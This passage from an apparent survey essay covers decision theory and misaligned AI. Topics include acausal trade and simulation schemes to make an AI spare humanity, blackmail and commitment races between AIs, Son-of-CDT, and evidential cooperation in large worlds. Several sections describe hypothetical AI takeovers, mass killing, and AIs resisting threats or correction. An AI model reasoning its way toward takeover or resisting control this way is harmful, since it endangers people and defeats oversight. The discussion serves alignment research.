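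Soares replied that his work is for worlds where effort can still make a difference. He had meant 75 coincidences as the point at which the survivors could no longer afford a star, not as an estimate of how many it would take to save the Earth. If the Earth is doomed, his best guess is that saving it would now take more than 75, though he had not thought about it in detail. He agreed that 75 would very likely have been enough fifty years ago, since different people would have been born.

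However, the earlier the survivors split off from us, the less reason they have to care. People who split off last year would remember the victims as themselves, but almost none of them survive if the outcome was already settled by then. People who split off centuries ago may survive more often, but they are more like distant cousins, and they would have a great many failed civilisations to rescue. Matolcsi answers that there are also more of these cousins, and that only the ratio of successes to failures matters.

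### Whom would the survivors pay?

A successful humanity would not know what the AIs in other branches wanted. Soares points out that some would want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. One commenter calculated that if it takes 100 bits to describe an AI's goal, there are 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) possible goals, and far too few planets to give some to an AI with each goal.

In the simulation version, this isn't a problem, because the simulators can see what each simulated AI wants and pay it accordingly. The AI in the real world only has to believe that it might be one of the simulated ones. In the trade version, Matolcsi suggests that survivors could choose a goal at random, in proportion to how often misaligned AIs have it. If a goal arises in one failed branch out of 2<sup>100</sup>, survivors would then pay toward it in one successful branch out of 2<sup>100</sup>.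 Both sides of the trade shrink by the same factor, so its terms stay the same.

In Soares's subtler version of the worry, the survivors have to guess which civilisations really died, but most of those they could imagine never existed in any branch of significant weight. He compared this to reconstructing a gas that was once compressed into the corner of a box. Describing a plausible arrangement of the particles today is easy, but picking one that could actually have come from that corner is very hard. If the survivors' guesses were too scattered, almost none of their payments would go to AIs that exist.

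Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that a panel of judges would side with him. While the two were settling the terms, Soares conceded that this argument was wrong. The survivors wouldn't have to guess, because they could watch real planets where life had evolved and wait for somebody to launch a misaligned AI. But Soares thinks this makes the pretence of a simulation pointless, because the watchers could offer to buy the AI's creators from it. He expects that the buyers would often be aliens with their own purposes, and that the result would be strange rather than nice.

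### Would they pay?

People who have succeeded may have better uses for their planets. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, in which case splitting resources between branches wastes them. Matolcsi concedes that the trade is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where it occurs, but he doubts that everyone in a good future would be one. If the eight billion people now alive divided the universe equally, 80 of them would together own one part in a hundred million.

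Matolcsi has promised to spend a lot of his own share this way. He wanted to bind his future self, who might be less generous after a million years of safety. Dai replied that people today have no way to bind their future selves. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour the vow if it concerned only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai answered that people give away small sums easily because extra money does little for them, but future utilitarians would have a good use for every planet.

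Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised against any firm commitment, because acausal trade could turn out to be dangerous. Matolcsi then weakened his promise so that it holds only if no serious, currently unknown objection appears. Turchin pointed out that the AI would also not know whether the survivors would pay, and might put the chance at one half. By the formula above, the survivors would then have to offer twice as much.

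Habryka doubts that people who care about human survival should want the trade. They could use the same planets to recreate the Earth in their own branch, which would probably be easier. The trade also leaves humanity with fewer planets overall, and it requires that humans succeed at alignment somewhere. He thinks it multiplies whatever success they have but cannot replace it. Greenblatt replies that many people care about those who would actually die in a takeover, and that the trade could save some of them.

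Both can be right, and Habryka's point about success matters to whether a sound decision theory is enough. The AI's decision theory lets it respond to an offer from another branch, but the offer comes from people who already care about humans and kept control of their own world by other means. If no such people existed anywhere, the same AI would follow the same decision theory and turn the Earth into paperclips.

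### Rival simulators

Other people or machines might also simulate young AIs and want something different from them. An AI that took this seriously could become so unsure of its simulators' wishes that it ignored them. Matolcsi thinks this is possible but unlikely, because few other explanations for a simulated Earth seem as plausible as a successful humanity. One commenter asked why the AI should not try to please the descendants of crows or whales instead. Matolcsi replied that such beings would probably not care much about their less intelligent relatives, whereas some of the humans running simulations might remember being afraid that an AI would kill their families.

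Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, argued that an AI could run rival simulations. After wiping out humanity, it could simulate young AIs and let them pursue their own goals. If AIs win far more often than humans, they can run far more simulations, and a young AI would conclude that it was probably in one of theirs. Nelson had listed a similar possibility in 2007. Matolcsi answers that simulations take few resources to run and that the AI would have to offer larger rewards than the humans do, which it has no reason to do. He reasons that a human might happily give up ten planets to save one, but a paperclip maximiser would not.

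Bushnaq doubted such an arms race would be necessary. He expected ordinary bargaining to give humans a share roughly in proportion to their chance of winning. He saw no way to tell whether that share would get them a billion years or one year. Greenblatt thought a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to keep people alive.

A powerful AI might also just dismiss the whole idea. Matolcsi regards this as one of the more serious objections. He first guessed that an AI with so little interest in abstract arguments could not manage a takeover, but then noted that some people are very shrewd in politics and would never act on an argument about simulations. The discussion has continued since. A post from February 2026 that links to Matolcsi's has the title *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*

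### An insurance pool for civilisations

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt proposed a wider version of the trade, in which many civilisations insure one another before they know which of them will fail. In his example, three inhabited planets each have an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to an AI, and each would give up a thousandth of its future resources to avoid extinction. They agree that any planet that succeeds will give some of its resources to the AIs that took over the others, in return for sparing their creators. Everyone then survives unless all three planets fail, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent.

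Soares objected that the more competent civilisations would realise this and decline to join the deal. He said that healthy people do not share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt answered that the smoker could have joined at age ten. He compared the deal to counterfactual mugging. A civilisation that reasoned according to updateless decision theory (UDT) would keep to the deal even after learning it was one of the lucky ones.

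Soares does not think that logical decision theory requires this. He agrees that a competent civilisation would pay to rescue branches in which its own history had gone wrong, but he expects it to find better uses for its insurance budget than rescuing strangers on badly run planets. It might, for example, insure against a rogue group of its own members launching an AI too early. He thinks a deal that attracts only civilisations that haven't yet considered how competent they are would fall through once they did.

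Greenblatt replied that nobody has to fool a more competent civilisation, because the pool could consist entirely of civilisations that look about as competent as humanity does now. Even if alignment turned out to be very hard, he would expect more than one in a thousand of them to keep control, which would be enough to pay for the rest. Soares's own rough calculation assumes that one civilisation in a thousand survives, that each survivor pays a millionth of its resources, and that the AIs give humanity a thousandth of the payment, keeping the rest to cover transaction costs and beat competing offers. Humanity then gets 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>, or a trillionth, of the universe.

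Soares's main remaining doubt was that the failures might be strongly correlated. If all three planets in Greenblatt's example always succeeded or failed together, the pool would leave each with the same 50 per cent chance of survival. The members would therefore do better to try different approaches to alignment, since one success could save them all. The title of a May 2025 post that links to the discussion is a question about whether civilisations should randomise for this reason.

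The two did not agree, although both thought that some distant civilisation was more likely to save humanity out of kindness than under an insurance contract. Greenblatt guessed that insurance had about a 35 per cent chance of making a difference if kindness alone was not enough.

### A tiny share after a violent takeover

Greenblatt, the commenter from the previous section, thinks it somewhat likely that a misaligned AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on humans, either because of payments like these or because it was slightly kind. In one estimate, he supposes that evolved species control 1 per cent of reality and will spend a millionth of that on saving others from extinction. The AIs would then receive one part in a hundred million of reality, which is about Matolcsi's highest estimate of the share of resources lost to a year's delay.

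These figures are guesses, but the case for a tiny share is much stronger than the case for half the universe, because the AI gives up very little and the people offering something in return value the share far more than the AI does. A trillionth of the reachable universe would still contain a vast number of stars.

It might, however, come too late for most people alive at the time of the takeover. The payment is small compared with what the AI gains by winning. If a star system is about 10<sup>−24</sup> of the reachable universe, an attack that raised the AI's chance of victory by one in a billion would be worth 10<sup>15</sup> star systems to it, while the penalty would be at most ten planets. Matolcsi expects that such an AI would not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would bomb the United States if that helped it to take over. The AI would also have to make its most consequential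 choices early, before it was good at predicting what people in other branches would do, so Greenblatt thinks ordinary acausal trade might fail then.

Greenblatt therefore warns that an AI that spends a tiny share of its resources on humans could still cause a catastrophe. He thinks it reasonably likely that a paperclip maximiser of this kind would kill hundreds of millions of people in the fighting, then round up most of the survivors and let them choose between being frozen and being killed. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

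## Threats, commitments and an aligned agent with a poor decision theory

Humans who had too little to offer an AI in exchange for sparing them might threaten it instead. Soares considers such a plan for an AI that cares only about its own reward signal, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Without the threat, this AI would take over and use everything it controlled to keep the signal at 1. Under the plan, humans in the few worlds where they survive would run a vast number of copies of the AI and give a reward of 0 to every copy that tried to betray them. An AI on the verge of taking over would conclude that it was probably one of the copies, so it would not betray the humans.

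The plan fails for most goals an AI might have. A paperclip maximiser, for example, does not care what its copies feel. Soares thinks the plan also fails for an AI that cares only about its reward, if that AI follows logical decision theory (LDT), because LDT agents don't give in to threats.

### Why an LDT agent refuses

Here, a threat is a declared intention to do something against one's own interests solely to change another agent's behaviour. Humans who say they will run copies of an AI to punish them are making a threat, because they would gain nothing else from doing so. A bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage is not making a threat, because repossession is in the bank's interest once the payments stop.

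Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to show why an agent can do better by refusing to pay. A researcher has read an AI's code and can predict perfectly what it will do. She has written a virus that, once released, will cost her and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. She is cautious, so she releases the virus only if she is sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, since $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An LDT agent has a policy of refusing, so she never releases the virus against it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if an FDT agent did find itself holding a blackmail letter, it should imagine that by refusing it would never have received the letter.

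EDT has a different weakness. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the AI would pay her $100 million if she asked. She asks only if there is no scandal and it would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse, and she explains this in her message. An EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, although the payment does nothing to prevent one. A policy of paying loses an average of about $100.2 million (0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million), while a policy of refusing loses an average of $600,000.

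Soares applies the same reasoning to the punished copies. If the AI gives in to threats, people will threaten it, and he supposes that its many copies will get an average reward of 0.5. If it refuses, nobody has a reason to run the copies, and there will very likely be one AI with a reward of 1. Humans might insist that they would carry out the punishment anyway, but they would then have to establish that the AI does not give in to threats and still spend resources punishing it for nothing. People who defend the threat because it might work would not do this. And if they would punish the copies whatever the AI did, it could not protect itself by behaving well.

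Whether refusal is the best policy depends on whom the AI expects to meet. Suppose it cannot distinguish stubborn threateners, who carry out their threats whether or not they work, from strategic ones, who threaten only agents that would give in. Let D be the loss from giving in, L the loss from the punishment, and *m* and *n* the numbers of stubborn and strategic threateners. Giving in to everyone loses D(*m* + *n*), and refusing everyone loses L*m*. Giving in is therefore better when

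*m* / (*m* + *n*) > D / L

With the researcher's figures, the AI should pay if more than two thirds of its possible blackmailers are stubborn.

Soares strongly suspects that the real population is nothing like this, partly because an AI that gave in would change it. Other agents could profit by rewriting themselves to be stubborn and hiding the evidence. These agents belong with the strategic threateners in the formula, because they would not have rewritten themselves if the AI refused. Soares is less certain about a species that punishes out of instinct rather than calculation. He still leans towards refusal, since an AI that gave in to such species could lose most of its territory if they were common.

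A sound decision theory therefore makes a hostile machine harder to control. The threat could still work on a CDT agent that thought it might be one of the copies.

### An aligned AI that follows CDT

If CDT agents are easy to exploit, an AI with good goals might also need a sound decision theory. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, doubted this in a 2018 Facebook discussion. He was more than 99 per cent confident that an aligned superintelligence that followed CDT would lead to what he called an "existential win". He agreed with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, on almost everything else, but thought it would do more good by working on other problems instead of decision theory, such as how to give an AI goals about the outside world.

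Yudkowsky's reply conceded part of this. He thought the first very capable AI should have only a limited task, such as preventing a disaster when somebody else builds an unaligned AI three months later. A CDT agent might manage that if it was not superintelligent in every field, could not freely rewrite itself, and thought only about things close to it in space, time and probability. But he considered CDT unsuitable for an AI meant to work out what humanity would want on reflection and then do it, because an LDT agent could take nearly everything from such an AI.

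His example was the ultimatum game, which he had analysed in *Ultimatum Game* (2016). An experimenter offers two players $10. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide it, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. They play only once.

When two players split $10 in the ultimatum game, a CDT responder accepts a single cent because a cent is better than nothing. A CDT proposer does just as badly against an LDT responder. *Ultimatum Game* describes a version with whole-dollar offers, in which the proposer simulates the responder and discovers that it refuses anything below $9. The proposer treats this as a fixed fact, offers $9 and keeps $1. If the players can divide the money into cents, the LDT agent can hold out for $9.99. Its refusal is a threat, since turning down $9 would lose it $9, and the threat works because the CDT agent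 gives in. An aligned AI that lost this game would miss out only on gains from trade, but blackmail could also take what it already had.

Cohen asked why a CDT agent could not replace itself with something that nobody could exploit before any dangerous rival appeared.

### Son-of-CDT

CDT agents have reasons to rewrite themselves. Suppose one is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. If it can rewrite itself before the copying, it will make itself cooperate, because the change will cause its copy to cooperate too. If it first gets the chance after the copying, it will not make this change, because changing its own code can no longer affect the copy.

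Soares and Fallenstein say that a CDT agent that can rewrite itself will generally become one that accounts for predictions and copies made after the rewrite, but not for those made from its earlier code. Decision theorists at MIRI call the result Son-of-CDT. It does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the rewrite and badly in those that began before it.

Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case shows how an opponent could exploit this. The researcher with the virus now has a copy of the AI's original code. Before she decides whether to release the virus, the AI can bind itself never to pay. If its code leads it to do so, she can predict this and will leave it alone. But a CDT agent sees no connection between its own choice and the choice of the AI in her model. If the AI in the model binds itself, she will not release the virus, whatever the real AI does. If it does not,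 she will release the virus, and the real AI will be better off if it can still pay. The agent therefore declines to bind itself. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to stop somebody from binding it.

Yudkowsky told Cohen that the same thing happens in the ultimatum game. The CDT agent expects the LDT agent to insist on $9.99 whatever successor the CDT agent builds, and it cannot see this as depending on which successor it chooses. It therefore builds one that pays. In Yudkowsky's words, "CDT agents lose all the precommitment wars", and so do the agents they build.

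Cohen doubted that "Son-of-CDT" is defined clearly enough for an LDT agent to single out. Cohen argued that the term could not cover every agent created after the first CDT agent, because some humans have already followed CDT, and the term might then cover an LDT agent whose human designer descended from one of them. Also, if an LDT agent would treat any kind of agent fairly, a CDT agent would have a reason to build that kind. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that nearly all CDT agents should end up building.

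Another participant, Linda Linsefors, pointed out that the LDT agent would have to know its opponent's history. A successor could escape exploitation by making the right changes to its code and hiding its origin, or at least leaving the LDT agent unsure about it. This seems plausible, because holding out for $9.99 is a good policy only against proposers that give in, and may earn nothing against others.

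Cohen's last objection was that the first AI may have no rival. An AI without limits on its abilities will gain a decisive advantage and ensure that nobody builds anything able to challenge it. Even a limited AI counts as a success only if it can prevent such challengers, and after that Cohen saw nothing more to gain from a better decision theory. He admitted that relying on this point would concede a good deal to Yudkowsky.

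The objection is strong on Earth, but it does not cover AIs built by aliens, whose creation no AI on Earth could prevent. However, if the nearest expansionist aliens are as far away as Matolcsi thinks, an aligned CDT agent might lose a lot of distant territory while the people it cared about stayed safe.

LDT agents also might not come out ahead. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) presents Dai's case, in which 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas without seeing each other's code. The LDT agents have to cooperate with everyone, because otherwise they would defect against one another. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, if each agent plays every other agent once, each LDT agent earns 98 × 3 = 294 points, and the CDT agent earns 99 × 5 = 495.

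Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AIs, argues that CDT agents can also get most of the benefits of cooperation by ordinary means. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he describes a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. A CDT agent can adopt such a program before it plays, if the players can read each other's code. For similar reasons, some philosophers who think that CDT correctly defines a rational choice accept that nobody should build an AI that always follows it. Under CDT, the rational choice is to build whatever kind of agent will have the best effects.

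### Commitment races

Two agents that are both good at making commitments can still ruin each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, describes the danger in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). The simplest example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The table shows illustrative scores for one driver.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
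|---|---|---|
| Driver swerves | 0 | −1 |
| Driver goes straight | 5 | −100 |

If a driver thinks the other will swerve with probability *p*, going straight is better when 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > −(1 − *p*), or *p* > 99/104, which is about 95 per cent. If she throws her steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see, he is almost certain to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to do this first, and if both do it at once, they crash.

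Kokotajlo worries that AIs could do something similar when they rewrite themselves. In his example, two AIs think briefly about game theory, and each alters its own code to punish anybody who tries to bully it. But they define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, these commitments force them into all-out war.

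The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable definitions of a fair bargain, but they can give different divisions. Suppose two AIs, A and B, have 100 star systems to divide. A wants as many as possible, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to fight unless it gets 67, and B unless it gets 50, no division satisfies both.

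Good values don't prevent this. Kokotajlo says that if an aligned AI ended up in fights with agents that have other values, people would wish they had built a paperclip maximiser. He does not spell out why, but one reason is that an enemy that wants to punish an agent will attack what the agent cares about, which for an aligned AI is people rather than paperclips.

Humans seldom get into such standoffs, but Kokotajlo gives reasons why AIs might. An AI can bind itself just by changing its code, and can make its commitments more believable than a human's. It may also be harder to retaliate against and need a good reputation less. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and imagines how badly this would have gone if she could have bound herself to do it. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he would not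 be surprised if bargaining mattered more than aligning an AI's values.

The race depends on whether an agent commits before or after it learns what the other has committed to, and not necessarily on which agent commits first in clock time. Dai therefore worries that an AI could lose bargaining power by thinking too long about its opponent. An opponent that knows the AI is simulating it in detail has a reason to commit to accepting only a deal that favours itself, since the AI will discover the commitment and adapt to it. Dai thinks an AI is more likely to go wrong through a subtle error like this than by choosing CDT or Son-of-CDT.

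One proposed remedy is for an agent to refuse to simulate its opponent until it has made its own commitment. The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* relied on this idea, but within days its author announced a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the solution might stop a small overlap between two sets of demands from escalating into disaster.

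In his fiction, Yudkowsky proposes a different remedy, which is to give in at random, with a probability just low enough that demanding too much brings no gain. In the game of chicken above, the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. If one driver commits to going straight instead, the other can swerve 97 per cent of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than 2. This policy removes the incentive to commit, and if a driver commits anyway, the two usually still avoid a crash.

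The policy works only if the committed driver takes it into account, and DiGiovanni sees no guarantee of that. Each side gains by making its demand independent of the other's, so the other side may have committed without considering the policy. Updateless agents have the same problem. If two of them ignore whatever would weaken their position, including each other's demands, they are again playing chicken without being able to see each other, and they may have different beliefs about who will swerve.

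DiGiovanni also considers a procedure in which two AIs that reject each other's offers make a series of concessions, each slightly worse for both, until they agree. In his example, a misaligned AI called Clippy declines to take part. It is confident that Friendly, an aligned AI, would back down if there were a risk of war, and would demand more once the procedure had removed that risk. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined. DiGiovanni still expects that capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict.

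### Would capable AIs converge on one decision theory?

The danger would be smaller if all sufficiently capable AIs came to reason about bargains in the same way. In a later online discussion that quoted the exchange with Cohen, one commenter thought they would not. The commenter suggested that decision theories are more like values than factual beliefs, so there is no reason for all intelligent beings to arrive at the same one. CDT agents, for example, rewrite themselves into something different from what EDT agents become.

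Another commenter found this extremely unlikely and asked whether greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with their own copies. Even a CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate with copies that its rewriting can affect, but not with a twin too far away for any signal to reach. The second commenter accepted that convergence might be incomplete and compared it to learning from evidence. People who start with different probabilities tend to agree eventually, but someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability will never come to believe it. Decision theories might likewise fall into a few groups, with nearly all real minds in one of them.

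Stability alone does not show that a decision theory is sound. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, an FDT agent never has a reason to adopt another theory in a fair problem, which is roughly one that rewards agents for their choices rather than for the theory they follow. But an agent that follows Son-of-CDT also sees no reason to change its theory. Two AIs could improve themselves until they saw nothing left to fix and still disagree about whether to pay a blackmailer who had read their original code.

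DiGiovanni finds no clear evidence that competition would favour LDT. If some policy makes LDT agents richer, a CDT agent that foresees this can commit to the same policy. Some reinforcement learning algorithms also produce CDT-like behaviour in problems like Newcomb's. He adds that two AIs with the same theory could still bargain differently, because they might model the situation differently or notice different evidence about each other. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an AI has had to bargain with.

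If decision theories resemble values, an AI will not necessarily correct a bad one as it becomes more intelligent, because it would judge any correction by the theory it already had. Its designers would need to get the theory right or build the AI to let people resolve such questions.

### Why MIRI studied decision theory

The risk that an aligned AI might have a poor decision theory was one reason for MIRI's interest in the subject. Dai recalls a concern that an AI built before anyone had solved decision theory might give in to threats from distant agents, get caught in commitment races, or fail to cooperate with other AIs. One objection is that an intelligent machine would repair its own decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein replied with the Retro Blackmail case, in which a CDT agent resists the repair.

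Rob Bensinger of MIRI gives a different account in *Comment on decision theory*. He says that MIRI studied decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination reveal gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning, not because it was trying to make AIs "decision-theoretic". He has also said that the strange recommendations of CDT and EDT show that people are confused about how decisions work, and that removing this confusion would help to explain how optimisation works in general. The main worry, he said, was never that somebody would mistakenly build CDT into an AI. He did not mind if good reasoning arose in an AI without anyone designing it, as long as the AI was safe.

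The two accounts are compatible, though Bensinger plays down a danger that Soares and Fallenstein stressed. Soares and Fallenstein also argue that people who cannot define the best decision in theory are probably not ready to design methods for finding it in practice. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Cohen. He said that even designers who planned to build a limited CDT agent should understand LDT, so that they know which kinds of thought to keep the agent away from. By analogy, he would have more trust in a programmer who chose a simple sorting method over a better one if the programmer understood both.

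Dai doubts that human researchers can solve decision theory conclusively before somebody builds a superintelligence. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, he therefore puts more weight on building an AI that can find and fix its own philosophical mistakes. He compares this to looking for a method of factoring large numbers instead of trying to factor one by hand. Yudkowsky had objected to such plans in 2012, arguing that people who do not know how to solve a philosophical problem are unlikely to recognise a computation that would solve it. He compared the idea to a program that needs a thousand years of computing time to settle the question of free will. Dai answers that humans may already do philosophy well enough for an AI that started from their methods to correct the remaining errors, but that human decision-making is probably too far from the right theory for an AI to correct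 it in the same way.

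## Cooperation with distant civilisations

Non-human civilisations could also reward an AI for sparing humanity. A large enough universe contains a vast number of civilisations that no signal from Earth will reach, and some of them may care what happens here. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argued that agents in such a universe have reason to help one another even without contact. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor did some of the work on ECL, although according to CLR's *Overview* it is not currently a priority for the organisation.

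### Evidence about strangers

Oesterheld begins with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Each of 20 people sends in a C or a D without talking to the others. A C adds $2 to each other player's winnings, and a D adds $5 to the sender's own. Each player gets $38 if everyone sends a C and $5 if everyone sends a D.

Suppose the players think alike, so that choosing C should raise a player's estimate of the probability that each other player chooses C by *d*. Choosing C is then better when 19 × $2 × *d* > $5, or *d* > 0.13. With 2,001 players the threshold falls to 0.00125, so even a very weak link between the players' choices is enough when there are many players.

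Oesterheld thinks that agents across a large universe are playing a similar game. An agent who wants only to reduce suffering may live where little suffering remains, but be able to do a lot for agents who value art. Elsewhere, an art lover may already have all the art she can use, and be surrounded by suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help the other's cause is evidence that the other does the same. Even if 99.99 per cent of agents have never considered the matter, there may be a very large number who have. If an agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by 1 percentage point, the agent can expect 10 million more of them to do so.

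### The compromise utility function

The art lover doesn't know which agents exist or what each can do for her, so she cannot arrange swaps one by one. Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators instead adopt the same utility function, a weighted sum of their own:

*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the cooperators' utility functions and λ₁ to λₙ are their weights. Each cooperator then does whatever scores highest on *u*\* in its own part of the universe. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that they must all use the same weights to reach an outcome where none of them can be made better off without making another worse off.

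Suppose each of two agents weights its own utility twice as heavily as the other's, and each can either gain 1 for itself or give the other 1.5. Both keep the 1, because 2 × 1 is more than 1.5. With equal weights, both would give, and each would end up with 1.5.

Choosing the weights is difficult because utility functions have no natural scale. Multiplying one by 100 leaves its owner's choices unchanged but lets it dominate the sum. If each function were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a millionaire who compromised with a beggar would spend half her fortune on his wishes and get little in return, so she would refuse. Oesterheld therefore prefers weights that give everyone the same gain from cooperating, perhaps adjusted so that those who contribute more resources gain more. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, but finds that some cooperators can occasionally do better by leaving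 to form a smaller group.

On either approach, an agent's influence depends partly on what it can contribute. The people of a defeated Earth could contribute nothing, so they would matter to the compromise only if agents with resources shared their values or cared about them.

### When would sparing humans pay?

Suppose a paperclip maximiser has taken over the Earth. Let one unit be the resources the surviving humans need, which the machine could instead turn into one unit of paperclips. Some distant civilisations care about strangers, and value the survival of such a population as much as *v* units spent on their own goals. They can also make paperclips at the same rate.

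Under a compromise with equal weights, the machine should spare the humans if *v* is greater than 1. But it gains from joining the compromise only if its choice is good enough evidence of paperclips elsewhere. Let *r* be the number of units of paperclips that a distant civilisation makes in return. Let *d* now be the difference that sparing the humans makes to the probability of this payment, from the machine's point of view. Sparing them pays when

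*d* × *r* > 1

so the payment must be greater than 1/*d*. Oesterheld derives the same condition for two agents in general. If the civilisation pays with probability 0.8 when the machine spares its humans and 0.2 when it does not, *d* is 0.6 and the payment must be more than 1.67 units.

The distant civilisation has to make a similar calculation. It gives up *r* units, and if its own choice is equally good evidence about the machine's, it gains *d* × *v*. A payment that suits both sides must lie between 1/*d* and *d* × *v*, which is possible only if

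*v* > 1/*d*²

| Strength of the link (*d*) | Payment must exceed | Value of sparing humans (*v*) must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| 0.6 | 1.67 units | 2.8 units |
| 0.1 | 10 units | 100 units |
| 0.01 | 100 units | 10,000 units |

Matolcsi proposed that humanity's successful branches give up ten planets to save one. A civilisation willing to make the same trade would need a link of at least 0.32.

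The size of the universe helps less here than in the $2 game, where each player cares only about her own winnings. A paperclip maximiser wants paperclips everywhere, so it also loses when other paperclip maximisers spare their humans, and those are the agents most likely to reason as it does. Suppose there are M such machines and N generous civilisations, and that all members of each group choose alike. By sparing its humans, a machine learns that M units of paperclips are lost and that it can expect an extra N × *d* × *r* in return. By contributing, a civilisation loses N × *r* and gains M × *d* × *v*. M and N affect how much each civilisation has to contribute, but they cancel out of the condition on *v*, which remains *v* > 1/*d*².

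Treutlein's model contains the same effect. An agent must weigh what it gains from agents with other goals against what it loses when agents with its own goals compromise too. In one of his examples, with two kinds of agent, the gains from cooperation shrink roughly with the square of the probability that each kind assigns to meeting the other.

### What the argument needs

The argument depends on a large world, correlated choices and gains from trade. The large world is the least controversial of these, since several leading theories in physics imply a vast or infinite universe. The agents must also care about what happens in distant parts of that universe. A machine whose only goal is to keep its own reward signal high would gain nothing from what a distant civilisation could do.

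Trade also does not always produce gains. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants as many paperclips as possible and a king in another universe who wants as many staples as possible, each with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel that one ruler spends on the other's goal is unavailable for their own, so they have no reason to cooperate. Sparing humans could be different, because some civilisations might value it far more than anything else they could do with the same resources.

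The argument only requires an agent's decision theory to recommend cooperating with a near-copy in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which is a weaker requirement than UDT. EDT recommends this, and FDT is intended to. The agent doesn't have to choose a policy as if it hadn't yet made its observations, or predict what any particular civilisation will do. However, an ordinary CDT agent would ignore the argument.

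But an agent without UDT can also lose its reason to cooperate by learning too much about what the others will do. Oesterheld describes a player in the $2 game who is about to post her C when a postal worker, whose predictions have almost always been right, tells her that 18 of the 19 other players will choose D. Her own choice is now almost no evidence of theirs, so an EDT agent in her position switches to D. If the postal worker tells everyone what the others will do, they all have the same reason to switch, though a UDT agent would still send its C.

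A superintelligence might similarly estimate the behaviour of distant civilisations so precisely that its own choice gave it no further evidence of what they would do. Oesterheld, in *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, expects AIs to think of this danger early and commit themselves to cooperating before they acquire the knowledge. He also accepts that their decisions may correlate much less with those of evolved minds than evolved minds' decisions do with one another. This weaker correlation would matter less if the generous civilisations had handed their decisions to AIs. A correlation between the superintelligence's decisions and those of the civilisations rewarding it could save the people on Earth, even if those people's own decisions correlated with neither.

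### Whose values would the machine serve?

A machine that joined the compromise would serve the values of the other cooperators, and those values might be terrible. Oesterheld gives the example of 20 sadists who play the donation game, where the payoffs are hours in which to torture a slave. Cooperation gets them more hours of torture, so they would cooperate if they followed a sound decision theory.

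Distant cooperators might also object to how humans live. Oesterheld imagines billions of happy, law-abiding, artistic aliens who enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent creatures every year. Many humans would condemn this civilisation, and he suspects that many distant agents would condemn humanity for how it treats animals.

Dai argues that most of the agents trading in this way may be unaligned AIs that other civilisations created by accident. He thinks human civilisation is very likely to lose control to an AI, and he sees no reason to think our civilisation is unusual. Suppose that the weights reflect resources, and that paperclip maximisers hold 30 per cent of them and agents who want humans spared hold 1 per cent. A unit of resources is then worth 0.3 as paperclips and 0.01 × *v* as a home for humans, so the compromise favours sparing humans only if *v* is greater than 30 and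 no other use scores higher.

### Strong and weak neighbours

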